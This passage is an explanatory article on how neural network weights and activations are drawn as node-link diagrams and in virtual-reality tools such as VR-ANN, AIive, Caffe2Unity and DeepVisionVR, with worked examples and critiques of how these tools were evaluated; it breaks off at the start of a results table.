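# Node-link and virtual-reality views of neural network internals

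## What does a node-link picture of a neural network show?

A node-link diagram shows the elements of a network as points or shapes and the connections between them as lines. Teachers often use small node-link diagrams to explain artificial neural networks, the trained mathematical models behind most current artificial intelligence. Some software draws a real, trained network this way, sometimes in three dimensions or in a virtual-reality headset, so that a person can inspect its parts and see how they respond to an input.

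People want pictures of a neural network's internals because developers design the training process but don't write the network's behaviour down in advance. Its abilities come out of training, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind them.

### Neurons, weights and activations

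A neural network consists of many small computing units, called neurons, in a sequence of layers. In the simplest design each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and puts out a single number, its activation. For neuron j the calculation is

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i + b_j)

where the sum runs over all the neurons i that feed into j. The activation of neuron i is a_i, and w_ij is the weight of the connection from i to j, a number that scales the signal passing along it. The bias b_j is a constant belonging to neuron j. The activation function φ bends the result in some simple way. A common choice, ReLU, replaces any negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. At the start of the network the values a_i are the input itself, for example the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and at the end they are the answer, for example one score for each kind of object.

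Suppose two neurons with activations 0.5 and 2 feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.3, and the bias is 0.1. The sum is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0. If a different input lowers the second activation to 1, the sum becomes 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the neuron outputs 0.2. The weights and the bias are the same in both cases.

Training sets those weights and biases. The training program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight to reduce it. It repeats these steps many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still change with each input.

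Networks that process images usually contain convolutional layers, which work on small patches. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three. The network places it over one patch of the image, computes the same kind of weighted sum as above, moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats. The resulting grid of activations is a feature map. Its values are high wherever the patch resembles the pattern the filter responds to, such as a vertical edge. If a three-by-three filter stays inside the borders of a 28-by-28-pixel image, the feature map is 26 by 26, so nine weights and one bias produce 676 activations. A layer normally has many filters and so many feature maps, and filters in the next layer combine patches from all of them.

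Convolution complicates a node-link diagram because neurons in the same feature map share weights. Drawing every neuron in a 676-neuron feature map takes 6,084 lines, nine for each neuron, but those lines represent only nine different weights.

### Three things that a diagram can show

A node-link picture can show a network's architecture, its learned weights, or its activations for one input. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualisation tools, treats these as separate kinds of data, and a reader of any diagram has to know which one it shows.

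A network's architecture specifies which layers exist, how large they are and which feeds which. A drawing of it looks the same before and after training, and two networks with the same architecture can do entirely different jobs. A drawing of the weights depends on training but not on the input. Its lines usually vary in thickness or colour to show the size and sign of each weight. A drawing of the activations shows the network's response to a single input, so it differs between a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat.

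A node can stand for one neuron, a whole layer, or, in the dataflow graphs that programmers use, an operation such as multiplication. Its position can also be misleading. In an ordinary fully connected layer, the order of the neurons carries no information, because swapping two of them along with all their connections leaves the network computing the same function. In a feature map, however, each neuron's position corresponds to a place in the image.

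*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026), a recent teaching tool, puts all three kinds of data into one small diagram. It runs in a browser and trains a network while the user watches, for example on the Iris dataset, where the task is to identify which of three species a flower belongs to from four measurements. Each neuron appears as a labelled node with its current activation, and each connection as a line with its weight printed on it. Pointing at a neuron shows its weighted sum, including the bias.

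The program can also scale the thickness of each line to the size of its weight. Sharma and Rawassizadeh present this as visual feedback on which connections have the most influence, but that is only partly right. By the formula above, a connection passes on its weight times the incoming activation, so a thick line from a neuron whose activation is zero passes on nothing for that input.

### What a headset changes

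An immersive view is a three-dimensional display that surrounds the user and responds to head movement, usually through a headset. The headset shows each eye the scene from a slightly different position. In stereo vision, the brain uses the differences between the two images to judge distance. In head tracking, sensors follow the position and direction of the head, and the computer redraws the scene to match. If the user leans to one side, a node that was hidden behind another comes into sight. The user can also move through the scene by walking or using a hand-held controller.

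On an ordinary monitor, the computer flattens a three-dimensional scene into one image, which both eyes see. Distant nodes still look smaller, and near ones cover those behind them, but moving the head changes nothing, so the user has to turn the model with a mouse to see the far side. In *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments*, a survey covering all sorts of networks, Joos, Fischer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of display projective 3D, as opposed to stereoscopic 3D. They regard navigation as indispensable for networks drawn in three dimensions, since the viewpoint strongly affects which features a person can make out. Hohman and colleagues caution that a flat screen may be a poor medium for comparing exact distances in three-dimensional scatter plots, and the same caution applies to networks.

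Stereo vision, head tracking and a surrounding scene are separate features, and a display may have only some of them. Some 3D monitors provide stereo vision but no head tracking, and a tracked tablet lets people walk around a virtual object without seeing it in stereo. Joos and colleagues count both as immersive, along with large flat display walls, so a finding about "immersive" displays may come from equipment quite unlike a headset.

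### The 2020 hypothesis

In *An Immersive Node-Link Visualization of Artificial Neural Networks for Machine Learning Experts*, Bellgardt, Scheiderer and Kuhlen (2020) of RWTH Aachen University note that node-link diagrams are familiar in teaching but rare elsewhere. They hypothesise that large diagrams of full networks could be useful even to machine-learning experts. To explore the idea, they built a virtual-reality tool for convolutional networks, adapted it to a research project and asked experts for their opinions, which were favourable.

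Hohman and colleagues reported in 2018 that node-link diagrams were the most common way to visualise architectures and the size of weights. Some of the tools they describe were for professional developers, so the claim of rarity needs qualification. They also found that such diagrams work well for small networks but become cluttered as the number of links grows. The 2020 proposal was unusual because it involved drawing a whole network at large scale for people who already know how networks work.

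The claim that experts benefit from seeing the full network as nodes and links is separate from the claim that an immersive view makes such a diagram more useful. The first could be true on any screen, even if the second is false. Bellgardt (2025) argues for the second by analogy in his doctoral dissertation, *Increasing immersion in machine learning pipelines for mechanical engineering*. Immersion can give people a sense of presence, in which virtual things seem more real and invite more direct engagement, and he proposes that data can acquire a similar "data presence". He also acknowledges a lack of research on what immersion does for abstract data. A neural network's weights are abstract in this sense because they have no shape of their own for a headset to reproduce, as a building or a molecule does, so a designer has to invent one.

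### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Whether a diagram is useful depends on its purpose. Interpretability research tries to make the workings of trained models understandable to people, although Hohman and colleagues found no agreed definition of "interpretability". Sharkey and colleagues propose a demanding test for the branch that studies internal mechanisms. They say that understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the same branch, similarly defines the aim as causal understanding of a model's components, beyond surface correlations.

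A tool can fall well short of that and still help people. They may like it, find it easy to use, learn from it how neural networks work in general, or become able to predict or explain what a particular model does. A student can learn from a diagram how weighted sums work without learning why the network reads a certain handwritten 4 as a 9. An expert already has the general knowledge, so predicting or explaining a particular model's behavior matters most for the 2020 hypothesis.

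Questionnaires record liking and ease of use, and a test of general concepts, ideally given before and after, can record learning. Testing whether people understand a particular model requires a task they can get wrong. The usual one is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and predict the model's output. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also describes a counterfactual version in which participants change an input to make the model give a specified answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured success by the change in how accurately people predicted a model's output after seeing explanations, and collected their ratings of the explanations separately.

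Some of the confusion comes from the scales used to measure explanations. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) notes that the system causability scale, a major scale for the quality of explanations, grew out of an earlier usability scale and covers both support for causal understanding and ease of use. Reading an explanation correctly is also different from understanding the model, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the two as separate properties. A user who correctly reports that a line in a node-link diagram is thick has understood the drawing, but may still be unable to say what the model will do.

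Experiments on other kinds of explanation suggest that the difference matters in practice. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age at which to claim a US Social Security pension. During practice, one group received informative explanations, one received empty ones that added nothing new, and one received none. The two groups that received explanations found them equally satisfying. On a later test without help, the group with informative explanations made smaller errors than the group with empty ones. It also earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups, though its advantage in raw error over the group with no explanations was not statistically significant. The study used text explanations of pension rules, so it bears on satisfaction ratings in general and not on diagrams.

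*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether people understand a model. Its 200 participants saw line charts with highlighted regions and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each chart, first in 20 practice trials with feedback and then in 20 test trials without it. The researchers controlled how well the highlighting matched the region that decided the AI's answer. Even when it matched perfectly, only some participants predicted well above chance. People's ratings of their own experience tracked their accuracy only in that condition. This is a problem for any study that relies on self-report, since users of a real tool cannot check how faithful its picture is. Some participants also predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so a thorough study would test both prediction and explanation.

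To evaluate NeuroViz, Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students who had already studied neural networks to explore seven visualisation tools for five to seven minutes each, with no fixed tasks. NeuroViz averaged 80.97 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire. TensorFlow Playground, an established browser tool for experimenting with small networks, averaged 77.82, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. When students ranked five of the tools by usefulness for understanding the model, NeuroViz narrowly came first, and Sharma and Rawassizadeh infer that participants found it the most helpful for understanding model behaviour.

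That fairly reports what the students thought, but no student had to predict how a trained network would classify a new flower, or say which connections led it to mistake one species for another. Sharma and Rawassizadeh mostly write of "perceived" transparency and leave measuring learning to future work.

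## How are weights and activations turned into a three-dimensional scene?

A trained network is stored as long lists of numbers, none of which gives a neuron's position in space. A program that draws the network has to read these numbers, define what a node represents, position the nodes, select which links to draw, and turn other numbers into colour, size and transparency. It also has to let the viewer pick out parts of the scene. Bellgardt designed a software framework, ANNtoNIA, to simplify this work for immersive views, but designers still have to decide what position and line thickness should mean.

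### From a model file to a set of nodes

Oberhauser's *VR-ANN* describes a virtual-reality prototype that starts by reading a network's architecture and weights from a file in the format of Keras, a popular programming library for neural networks. The file is a compressed archive, with one part for the layers and their settings and another for the weights. It contains no activations, so the prototype runs an input through the network and keeps the output of every layer instead of only the last one.

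If each node is a neuron, each link has one weight and the drawing closely follows the calculation. For convolutional layers, a designer may prefer one node for each feature map, which greatly reduces the number of nodes but makes each link represent a grid of weights. With three-by-three filters, nine weights connect a feature map to one in the next layer, and the program must reduce them to a single number to choose the link's thickness. Averaging them is risky because positive and negative weights can cancel. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right responds strongly to vertical edges, but its weights average zero, so the link would vanish. Averaging the absolute values gives about 0.67, which keeps the link but loses the signs.

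A node can also represent an entire layer, and a link then means only that one layer feeds another. In dataflow graphs, nodes represent operations. Hohman and colleagues describe some tools that draw only these nodes and others that add nodes for the data passing between operations. None of these drawings shows individual weights.

### Layered placement

Each layer's neurons are usually placed on their own flat plane, and the planes are lined up in the order of the calculation. VR-ANN arranges a layer's neurons as spheres on the smallest square grid that will hold them, starting at the bottom left. A layer of 50 neurons gets an eight-by-eight grid with 14 empty slots, which don't represent anything in the network.

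According to Oberhauser, the Aachen tool by Bellgardt and colleagues stacks circular layers. Placing nodes around the rim of a circle leaves the middle clear but takes more room than a square grid. With 784 nodes spaced one unit apart, the ring is about 250 units across, while the grid is 27.

In all these arrangements, position along the main axis shows how far the calculation has progressed. Position within a plane has meaning only in a feature map or an input image. Links that skip a layer, which some architectures use, are hard to show clearly in a layered layout because a straight line from the first plane to the third passes through the second and can appear to touch a neuron there.

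Joos and colleagues distinguish exocentric views, in which the user looks at the network from outside, from egocentric views, in which the user stands inside it. The same stack of planes can be used for both, although a user standing between two planes sees only part of the network at a time.

### Force-directed layout

Force-directed layout finds positions by simulating pushes and pulls. In the version by Fruchterman and Reingold (1991), in *Graph Drawing by Force-directed Placement*, linked nodes attract each other and all nodes repel each other. For two nodes at distance d, the forces are

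attraction (linked nodes only): f_a(d) = d²/k

repulsion (every pair): f_r(d) = −k²/d

where k is the ideal distance between nodes. Fruchterman and Reingold set it to k = C√(area / number of nodes), with a constant C that they found by experiment. The two forces cancel when d²/k = k²/d, which happens at d = k. If k is 1, a linked pair at distance 2 has an attraction of 4 and a repulsion of 0.5, so the nodes move together. At distance 0.5 the attraction is 0.25 and the repulsion 2, and they move apart.

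The program normally starts with random positions. In each round, it adds up the forces on every node and moves the node in the resulting direction, up to a maximum distance. That maximum shrinks over time, so the nodes make large moves early on and small corrections later. Fruchterman and Reingold drew flat pictures, but the same forces work in three dimensions if the program adds a third coordinate and calculates k from a volume and a cube root. Calculating repulsion for every pair is slow, since a network of 922 nodes has 424,581 pairs. Fruchterman and Reingold's faster variant ignores repulsion between nodes more than 2k apart.

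Position now depends on the connections, so nodes tend to end up close together if a link joins them or if they share many neighbours. The direction from one node to another has no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole layout changes none of the forces. A different random starting layout can also produce a different picture of the same network.

In its original form, the method suits a fully connected network badly. If four inputs feed eight neurons, and all eight feed the same three outputs, then all eight have exactly the same neighbours. Their connections give the layout no basis for separating them, so the random starting positions determine which neuron ends up where. Fruchterman and Reingold also wanted links to be uniform in length, so their method was not designed to show a link's strength by its length.

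A designer can get round this by multiplying the attraction by the size of the weight. For a single pair of nodes, the forces then balance at a distance d = k/∛|w|, so a weight of 8 gives half the distance of a weight of 1. In a full network, hundreds of other forces act on the same two nodes, so a viewer cannot recover the weight from the distance. A force-directed layout may still show loose groups of strongly connected neurons, which a grid cannot show. But unless the designer confines each layer to its own plane, the layout loses the clear order of the layers, so it is a poor choice for somebody who wants to follow an input through the network. Oberhauser mentions one virtual-reality tool, AIive, that uses a force-directed view.

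### What a thick line means

After placing the nodes, the program sets the appearance of each link. A link's thickness can represent its weight or its contribution (the weight times the incoming activation), and these two choices can give opposite impressions.

Take a ReLU neuron with three incoming links and a bias of −0.1.

| Link | Incoming activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
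| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.33, and with the bias the neuron outputs 0.23. If thickness follows the absolute weight, the third link is the most prominent, although it contributes nothing for this input, and the first is one-tenth as wide. If thickness follows the contribution instead, the first link is the thickest, the second is slightly thinner and the third disappears.

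The drawing by weight still correctly shows what training produced. If another input raises the third activation to 0.5, that link contributes −1.0, the sum falls to −0.77 and the neuron outputs zero. A viewer therefore needs the weights to see what the neuron could respond to, and the contributions to see how this input led to 0.23. Whether contributions explain the model's final answer is a harder question. Neither set of lines includes the bias, which has no link of its own, so a program has to show it on the node or in a label for the visible numbers to add up.

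Some tools combine weights and activations. In VR-ANN, the diameter of a line shows its relative weight, and after the user runs an input, the program colours the top five routes through the network green. Oberhauser calls these routes the "most active" in one place and the "most frequent activation paths" in another, but gives no formula, so it is unclear what the green lines represent.

If the program scales line thickness separately for each neuron, a contribution of 0.18 at one neuron can look as large as a contribution of 18 at another. A single scale for the whole network avoids this but may make entire layers too faint to see. Making a sphere's radius proportional to a node's activation exaggerates differences, because doubling the radius gives the sphere four times the area on the screen and eight times the volume. In perspective, unlike in a flat diagram, a line twice as far away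 looks half as thick. Stereo vision and movement may help the viewer correct for this, but distance affects colour less than thickness.

### Choosing which links to show

A program can draw every link or filter them first. The most common filter is a threshold. A threshold on weights can hide links that contribute a lot. In the worked example, hiding all weights smaller than 0.5 would remove the first link, which contributes more than either of the others, and keep the third. A threshold on contributions avoids this mistake, but it can hide many small contributions that add up to a large one. A hundred links contributing 0.01 each add more to a neuron than one link contributing 0.5.

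Selection is often safer because it shows all of one node's links at once. *Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (2019) describes two earlier 3D tools, TensorSpace.js and a node-link view by Harley, in which pointing at an element shows its connections. In VR-ANN, selecting a neuron hides every link that does not touch it. The program then prints the incoming weights above the neurons they come from and displays the selected neuron's bias and output. This gives the viewer nearly everything needed to recalculate that neuron's sum. A single selection doesn't show how the neuron fits into the rest of the network, so the viewer has to work that out from many separate selections.

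### Edge bundling

Edge bundling keeps the links but bends those that run close together into shared curves. It is meant to reduce the clutter that Hohman and colleagues call a "hairball", and they note its use in CNNVis, a tool for viewing convolutional networks.

*Visualization of Neural Networks*, Rogawski's 2020 master's thesis from Koblenz, adapts a method for bundling lines that Hurter, Ersoy and Telea published in 2012. The original method divides each line into points and spreads each point into a small smooth bump. The bumps add up to a density map, which is high where many lines run close together. It then moves every point a short way uphill on this map, smooths out the kinks in the lines, and repeats the process with narrower bumps, until lines that began fairly close together lie on the same ridge.

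Bundling makes the picture tidier and broad patterns easier to see, but it hides which node connects to which. If links from A to X and from B to Y merge in the middle, the picture is the same as it would be for links from A to Y and from B to X. Positive and negative links may share a bundle even if their contributions cancel. The bundle also looks like a physical channel, although each link's signal in the network stays separate until it reaches the next neuron.

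### Rogawski's drawing by importance

Rogawski wanted a better way to decide what to emphasise than weight size. The thesis estimates how much each neuron matters for recognising each class of input, and uses the estimates to set placement, bundling and transparency.

The estimates come from modified copies of the trained network, one for each class. For a network that reads handwritten digits there are ten copies. In each one, Rogawski replaces the output layer with two neurons, one for the chosen digit and one for everything else, and inserts a batch normalisation layer between every pair of existing layers. Such a layer rescales each incoming value x to a standard range and then computes

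y = γx̂ + β

where x̂ is the rescaled value and γ and β are numbers that it learns. The original weights stay frozen while the added parts train on a set of images, half of them showing the chosen digit and half an even mix of the others. Rogawski takes the learned γ of each neuron as its importance for that digit, so every neuron ends up with ten importance values. Multiplying these by the absolute weight of a link gives the importance of the link. Unlike a contribution, this quantity does not belong to any single input, but to a class of inputs.

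The drawing starts from square grids on parallel planes. The neurons then move within their planes towards others with similar importance values and away from dissimilar ones. At each point x of the plane, the program calculates

ψ(x) = ‖P(x)‖ (cos θ − τ)

where P(x) is the combined importance of the neurons around that point and θ is the angle between P(x) and the moving neuron's own list of importance values. The neuron climbs towards higher values of ψ. The threshold τ rises during the process, so neurons first gather in the middle and later separate into groups. Closeness here means that two neurons matter for the same digits, whether or not they share strong connections. The links go through a similar procedure, which makes a bundle more informative than usual because its members have similar importance. In a layer whose nodes are pixels, however, this movement gives up the match between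 position and place in the image.

The program then makes less important parts more transparent. With the settings recommended in the documentation for Rogawski's software, the importance ι affects opacity through the expression 1.1ι − 0.1. An importance of 1 gives full strength, 0.5 gives 0.45, and the program leaves out anything below 0.1. Distance from the viewer also affects opacity, so a link may look faint because it is unimportant or because of where it is. Where objects overlap, each pixel takes the darkest value of each colour component. The program therefore doesn't have to sort thousands of objects by depth, but five hundred faint links of one colour, lying one behind another, look no darker than a single link. The viewer has to judge how many links are in a bundle from its width.

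Rogawski tested the importance estimates by pruning, which means removing links, and measuring how accurately the network still worked. The test network had 784 inputs, 128 neurons in a middle layer and ten outputs, connected by 101,632 links. Before pruning, it correctly classified 97.82% of the test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Rogawski removed the least important links first, without retraining, and compared three ways of ranking them. With 90% of the links gone, accuracy was 87.52% when links were ranked by γ and weight combined, 61.66% by weight alone and 45.81% by γ alone. The last figure is not quite comparable because γ alone ranks neurons rather than links, so the program had to remove all of a neuron's links at once.

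The evidence for this drawing is better than for most others like it. The top 10% of links in Rogawski's ranking can preserve most of the network's performance on their own, while the 10% with the largest weights cannot. Part of the difference may come from the same effect as in the worked example. Some pixels near the border of MNIST images are black in every training image, so the links from them carry no signal but keep their initial random weights.

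Rogawski's importance estimates gave the best results when training included a penalty on large values of γ. Without the penalty, accuracy after 90% pruning was only about 65%, little better than for weights alone. Rogawski suggests that the copies trained without it may have become quite different networks, in which case their importance values would not describe the original.

The test of importance for single digits is much weaker. Rogawski pruned the network by importance for one digit, then compared its accuracy at telling that digit from all others with its overall accuracy on all ten. The first score fell less, and Rogawski treats the growing gap as proof that the values resemble real importance to some degree. But the first score is a balanced accuracy over two classes, so guessing gives 50%, compared with about 10% for ten digits. Any pruning that ruins the network, even random pruning,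 will therefore open a gap of around 40 points. Pruning by the importance values for a different digit would have been a fairer comparison, but Rogawski doesn't report one.

Rogawski drew three networks with this architecture: one untrained, one trained normally and one trained with a penalty on large weights. The untrained network's neurons were more spread out, and the penalised network formed more isolated bundles. The pictures don't establish the software documentation's claim that the closer together the links are, the better that part of the network generalises to new data. According to the same documentation, the penalised network was the narrowest of the three, but it was about as accurate as the normally trained one.

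Preparing a drawing of a network with layers of 784, 81, 49 and 10 neurons took three to four minutes on a powerful desktop computer, but the finished model can be turned and viewed in real time. Rogawski added headset support in December 2022. The thesis includes no user study, and Rogawski leaves it to a future group of experts to evaluate whether such a tool would be usable in professional work.

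## What do the immersive tools built so far let a user see and do?

Developers have built immersive views of neural networks since at least 2018, and most follow one of two designs. One draws neurons as points or spheres joined by lines, which let a user follow individual weights. The other draws each layer as a flat panel of feature maps, with few or no connecting lines, and can show a much larger network.

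### Tools that draw neurons and links

Bellgardt and colleagues designed their 2020 tool for machine-learning experts working with convolutional networks. *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality*, a review by Inkarbekov, Monahan and Pearlmutter (2023) of 18 studies, describes a scene with neurons arranged in circles. The user flies through it and operates it with the hand-held controllers of a consumer headset, such as an Oculus Rift or an HTC Vive. Flying lets users move in any direction without walking, so the network can be far bigger than the room. Bellgardt's team adapted the tool for a research project, which Oberhauser says involved robotic image processing.

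AIive (2021), by Lyu, Li and Wang of the University of Toronto, aims to let people see, hear and touch a neural network's training, even if they have no technical background. Glowing spheres stand for the neurons in two hidden layers, between input and output. Thin white lines stand for the weights, and smaller weights have more transparent lines. To keep the scene simple enough for the headset, one red node stands for the whole input image of 48 by 48 pixels and one green node for all seven output categories. Each line from the red node therefore represents 2,304 weights, and Lyu and colleagues don't explain how the program combines them.

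The layout is force-directed. Attraction between two linked nodes is proportional to their weight w, whatever the distance between them, and repulsion falls with the square of the distance d. For a single pair, the forces balance when

k_a |w| = k_r / d², so d = √(k_r / (k_a |w|))

where k_a and k_r are adjustable constants. A weight four times as large halves the distance, although the pull of all the other nodes prevents a viewer from reading the weight off the picture. Neurons in the same layer have no link, but the program attracts them to each other as if they had a weight of 1. The simulation also has no friction. Fruchterman and Reingold's method shrinks the moves until the drawing settles, whereas nodes that lose no energy keep swinging, so a node's position at any moment depends partly on its motion. That suits a display meant to seem alive, but it makes the layout harder to read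 as data.

AIive's users change the network with their hands. They pause training by holding the left hand near the middle of the graph, and can then use the right hand to pull a new neuron out of a layer or push an existing one back into the layer's centre to delete it. With one hand at the ear, they raise or lower the other to change the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) or the momentum (how much of the previous adjustment carries over). A continuous tone rises and falls with the network's accuracy on images not used in training.

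Users can change weights by dragging a neuron, because the program recalculates its weights from the new distances. They listen to a tone as they drag and release the neuron where the tone is highest. This changes the network itself but gives only coarse control. In the example Lyu and colleagues illustrate, the hidden layers have three and four neurons, so a neuron in the first has five links, one to the input node and four to the next layer. Moving the neuron changes only three coordinates, so the user cannot set all five distances independently. A user may find a better position by ear but cannot test what any one weight does.

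A simple fully connected network sorts photographs of faces, and the display shows its weights and its progress in training. Lyu and colleagues describe no view of its activations. Inkarbekov and colleagues list the network as convolutional, which contradicts its makers' account, so their outline of the Aachen tool also deserves some caution, though Oberhauser confirms the circular layers.

VR-ANN (2025) is closer to an ordinary node-link diagram. Oberhauser intended it mainly for novices and occasional users, but suggests that more advanced users could benefit once models become too large for flat displays. A transparent box encloses the spheres of each layer, with a label giving the layer's type and number of neurons, and a larger box encloses the whole model. The user glides through the scene or jumps to a chosen spot, carrying a virtual tablet with controls for loading, training and running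 models. The user can also add, remove or configure layers, retrain the network and open graphs of its accuracy.

The display shows activations in less detail than weights. The thickness of each line always shows its weight, but a neuron's output appears as a number only when the user selects that neuron. Otherwise the user sees the five green routes, whose meaning is unclear. An option colours the lines from a list of 32 colours to make individual lines easier to follow, but these colours do not represent the weights.

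Oberhauser, who developed VR-ANN, evaluates it by demonstrating four scenarios: a comparison with TensorFlow Playground, building and training a network, analysing the Iris flower classifier, and displaying larger networks. Oberhauser leaves a user study for later. The paper argues that a connection is easier to follow in virtual reality because the lines are spread out in space, but the comparison consists of screenshots. The largest network has 982 neurons in ten layers, with the same four inputs and three outputs as the Iris classifier, a task that needs far fewer neurons. This scenario shows that the software can display a network of that size, but Oberhauser doesn't report learning anything about the network from the view.

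Oberhauser's extension, *VR-ML*, puts several models side by side. It arranges successive versions of a model as a tree that grows upwards, with a line from each version to the one it came from. Green panels mark layers added in a new version, red panels mark layers removed, and yellow text marks changed settings. Each model has its own controls on the front of its box, so that a user is less likely to retrain the wrong one among near-identical networks.

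These marks let the user compare architectures and settings, which is safer than comparing two trained networks sphere by sphere, because two versions could contain much the same neurons in different places. This problem doesn't arise within a single training run, where a slider lets the user step through the rounds of training and watch the weights change.

VR-ML also draws two other kinds of model. One is the random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and then vote. In Oberhauser's example, 99 trees classified a flower as one species and a single tree classified it as another. The user could step through the trees to find that one and follow its path, which the program colours green. The path fully explains the tree's vote because it includes every test the tree applied to the flower.

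Green routes through a neural network look similar but explain less of the result, because every neuron with a non-zero activation and a non-zero weight contributes to the next layer, including those off the five green routes. In one of Oberhauser's examples, the network's output was the species setosa, with a score of 0.3896. If the three scores add up to one, as they normally do in such a classifier, that is only slightly above an even split of about 0.33 each. In that case, a user who looked only at the green lines would see a clear path to setosa but not how close the scores were.

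### Tools that draw layers and feature maps

The German Aerospace Center produced some of the earliest tools of this kind. Bock and Schreiber (2018) proposed an interactive view of convolutional networks in *Visualization of neural networks in virtual reality using Unreal Engine*. Users could watch a network's internal processes and inspect its results, and special rendering techniques were meant to display large networks in real time.

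*Visualization and Exploration of Deep Learning Networks in 3D and Virtual Reality* (Schreiber and Bock, 2019) describes a tool that, according to Inkarbekov and colleagues, lets users explore layers at several levels of detail, interact with individual neurons and adjust training settings. Oberhauser points out that the tool draws no connections between layers, and that the paper does not discuss virtual reality beyond naming it in the title. It is therefore safer to treat the tool as a three-dimensional view than as evidence about headsets. The centre also made a separate tool for newcomers.

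Aamir, Tamosiunaite and Wörgötter (2021) built *Caffe2Unity*, which connects the machine-learning library Caffe to the game engine Unity. They used it to display AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They chose AlexNet because it is medium-sized and would respond quickly, and they designed the tool for both novices and experts. The user walks or jumps between panels showing filters and feature maps. Selecting a filter shows its connections, which the user can follow into deeper layers. The network is already trained, and the user can change only the image, by choosing another or drawing a black rectangle over part of it.

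Aamir and colleagues use Shapley values to identify the parts of an image that matter most. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are regions of the image, and the winnings are the network's score for some class. Suppose an image has two regions, a face and a body, and the score for "weasel" is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.6 with only the face visible, 0.3 with only the body visible and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the face first raises the score by 0.5, and revealing it second raises it by 0.6, so the face's Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The body's value is the average of 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.25. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.8. With more regions, the calculation averages over every order of revealing them, which soon becomes so slow that programs estimate it from a sample.

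Aamir and colleagues produced maps for three of AlexNet's convolutional layers using a photograph of a weasel, which the network classified correctly. The strongest positive values were around the animal's face. When they covered the most important region, the classification changed to "guinea pig", and the new map gave the highest values to the front of the body. Covering less important regions did not change the classification. Using the map to make a prediction and then checking it is good practice, but they report doing this for only one animal.

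The black rectangle raised the network's score for "notebook" above its score for "weasel", apparently because it looks like a notebook. Input masking adds something to an image as well as removing something, so a change in the network's answer may come from either.

Aamir and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute the larger Shapley values in deeper layers to the network's growing confidence. The regions were also larger there, and since the values of all regions add up to a fixed total, splitting the image into fewer pieces would raise each piece's share even if nothing else changed. They also say that only virtual reality makes this layer-by-layer view possible, but the maps are flat pictures, and an ordinary monitor can show three of them in a row.

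Caffe2Unity's layers are hard-coded for AlexNet, so a developer who wants to view another network has to edit the program. DeepVisionVR removes much of that work. *A walk in the black-box* (Linse, Alshazly and Martinetz, 2022) presents the tool, which is meant for developers, researchers and newcomers and displays networks written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The developer inserts a small module after each operation that should appear in the scene, and the module records a copy of the data and passes the data on unchanged. The developer also tells each module which modules come before it, and the program uses this information to draw the network's layout. Naming the wrong predecessor would presumably produce a wrong line in a picture that otherwise looks right.

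In the scene, each layer is a panel of feature maps, with negative activations in blue, zero in black and positive ones in white. Lines along the floor join the panels, and their labels name the operation between them. Where the network branches, the branches run side by side. Many popular networks have branches, such as the skip connections that carry a layer's output past the next few layers. Linse and colleagues say that earlier virtual-reality tools, including those from the German Aerospace Center, could not show such networks. Their own largest example is ResNet50, a common image classifier with tens of thousands of feature maps.

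The user picks up a photograph with a hand-held tool and places it on the input panel. The network then processes it and updates every feature map. The user can move and enlarge panels, save their contents and read two charts beside them, one for the layer's activations and one for its weights. The activation chart is needed because the colours don't show absolute values. No lines connect individual feature maps, and the weights appear only as an overall distribution, so the user can see that a feature map is active but not which earlier maps activated it. In this respect, the scene shows less of the mechanism than VR-ANN's view of a single neuron, although it is large and detailed.

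DeepVisionVR can also generate images by feature visualisation. The program starts with a photograph or random noise, x, and repeatedly changes its pixels to increase the average activation of one feature map, ā:

x ← x + η ∂ā/∂x

The derivative shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the average, and η sets the size of the step. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. These steps alone tend to produce unnatural images, so between steps the program slightly blurs, shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random. The user can then pick up the finished image and feed it back into the network to check that it activates the feature map.

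### What the DeepVisionVR case study found

Linse and colleagues used the software to study how networks memorise images, fitting particular training images instead of patterns that hold for new ones. They trained CovidResNet and CovidDenseNet, two compact networks designed to detect COVID-19 in lung scans, using two datasets. Caltech101 has 8,677 photographs in 101 categories, and the other dataset has 2,482 computed tomography (CT) scans from 120 people, about half of them with COVID-19. The researchers set aside a fifth of each for testing.

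They trained each network in three ways. Standard training used the correct labels and varied the images at random by cropping, flipping and adding noise. The second method shuffled the labels, so the network could succeed only by memorising. The third kept every original image with its correct label but added nine copies of each, every copy with its own random noise and a random label. All the networks classified their training images perfectly, but their accuracy on the test images differed greatly.

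| Network and data | Standard | Shuffled labels | Noisy copies |
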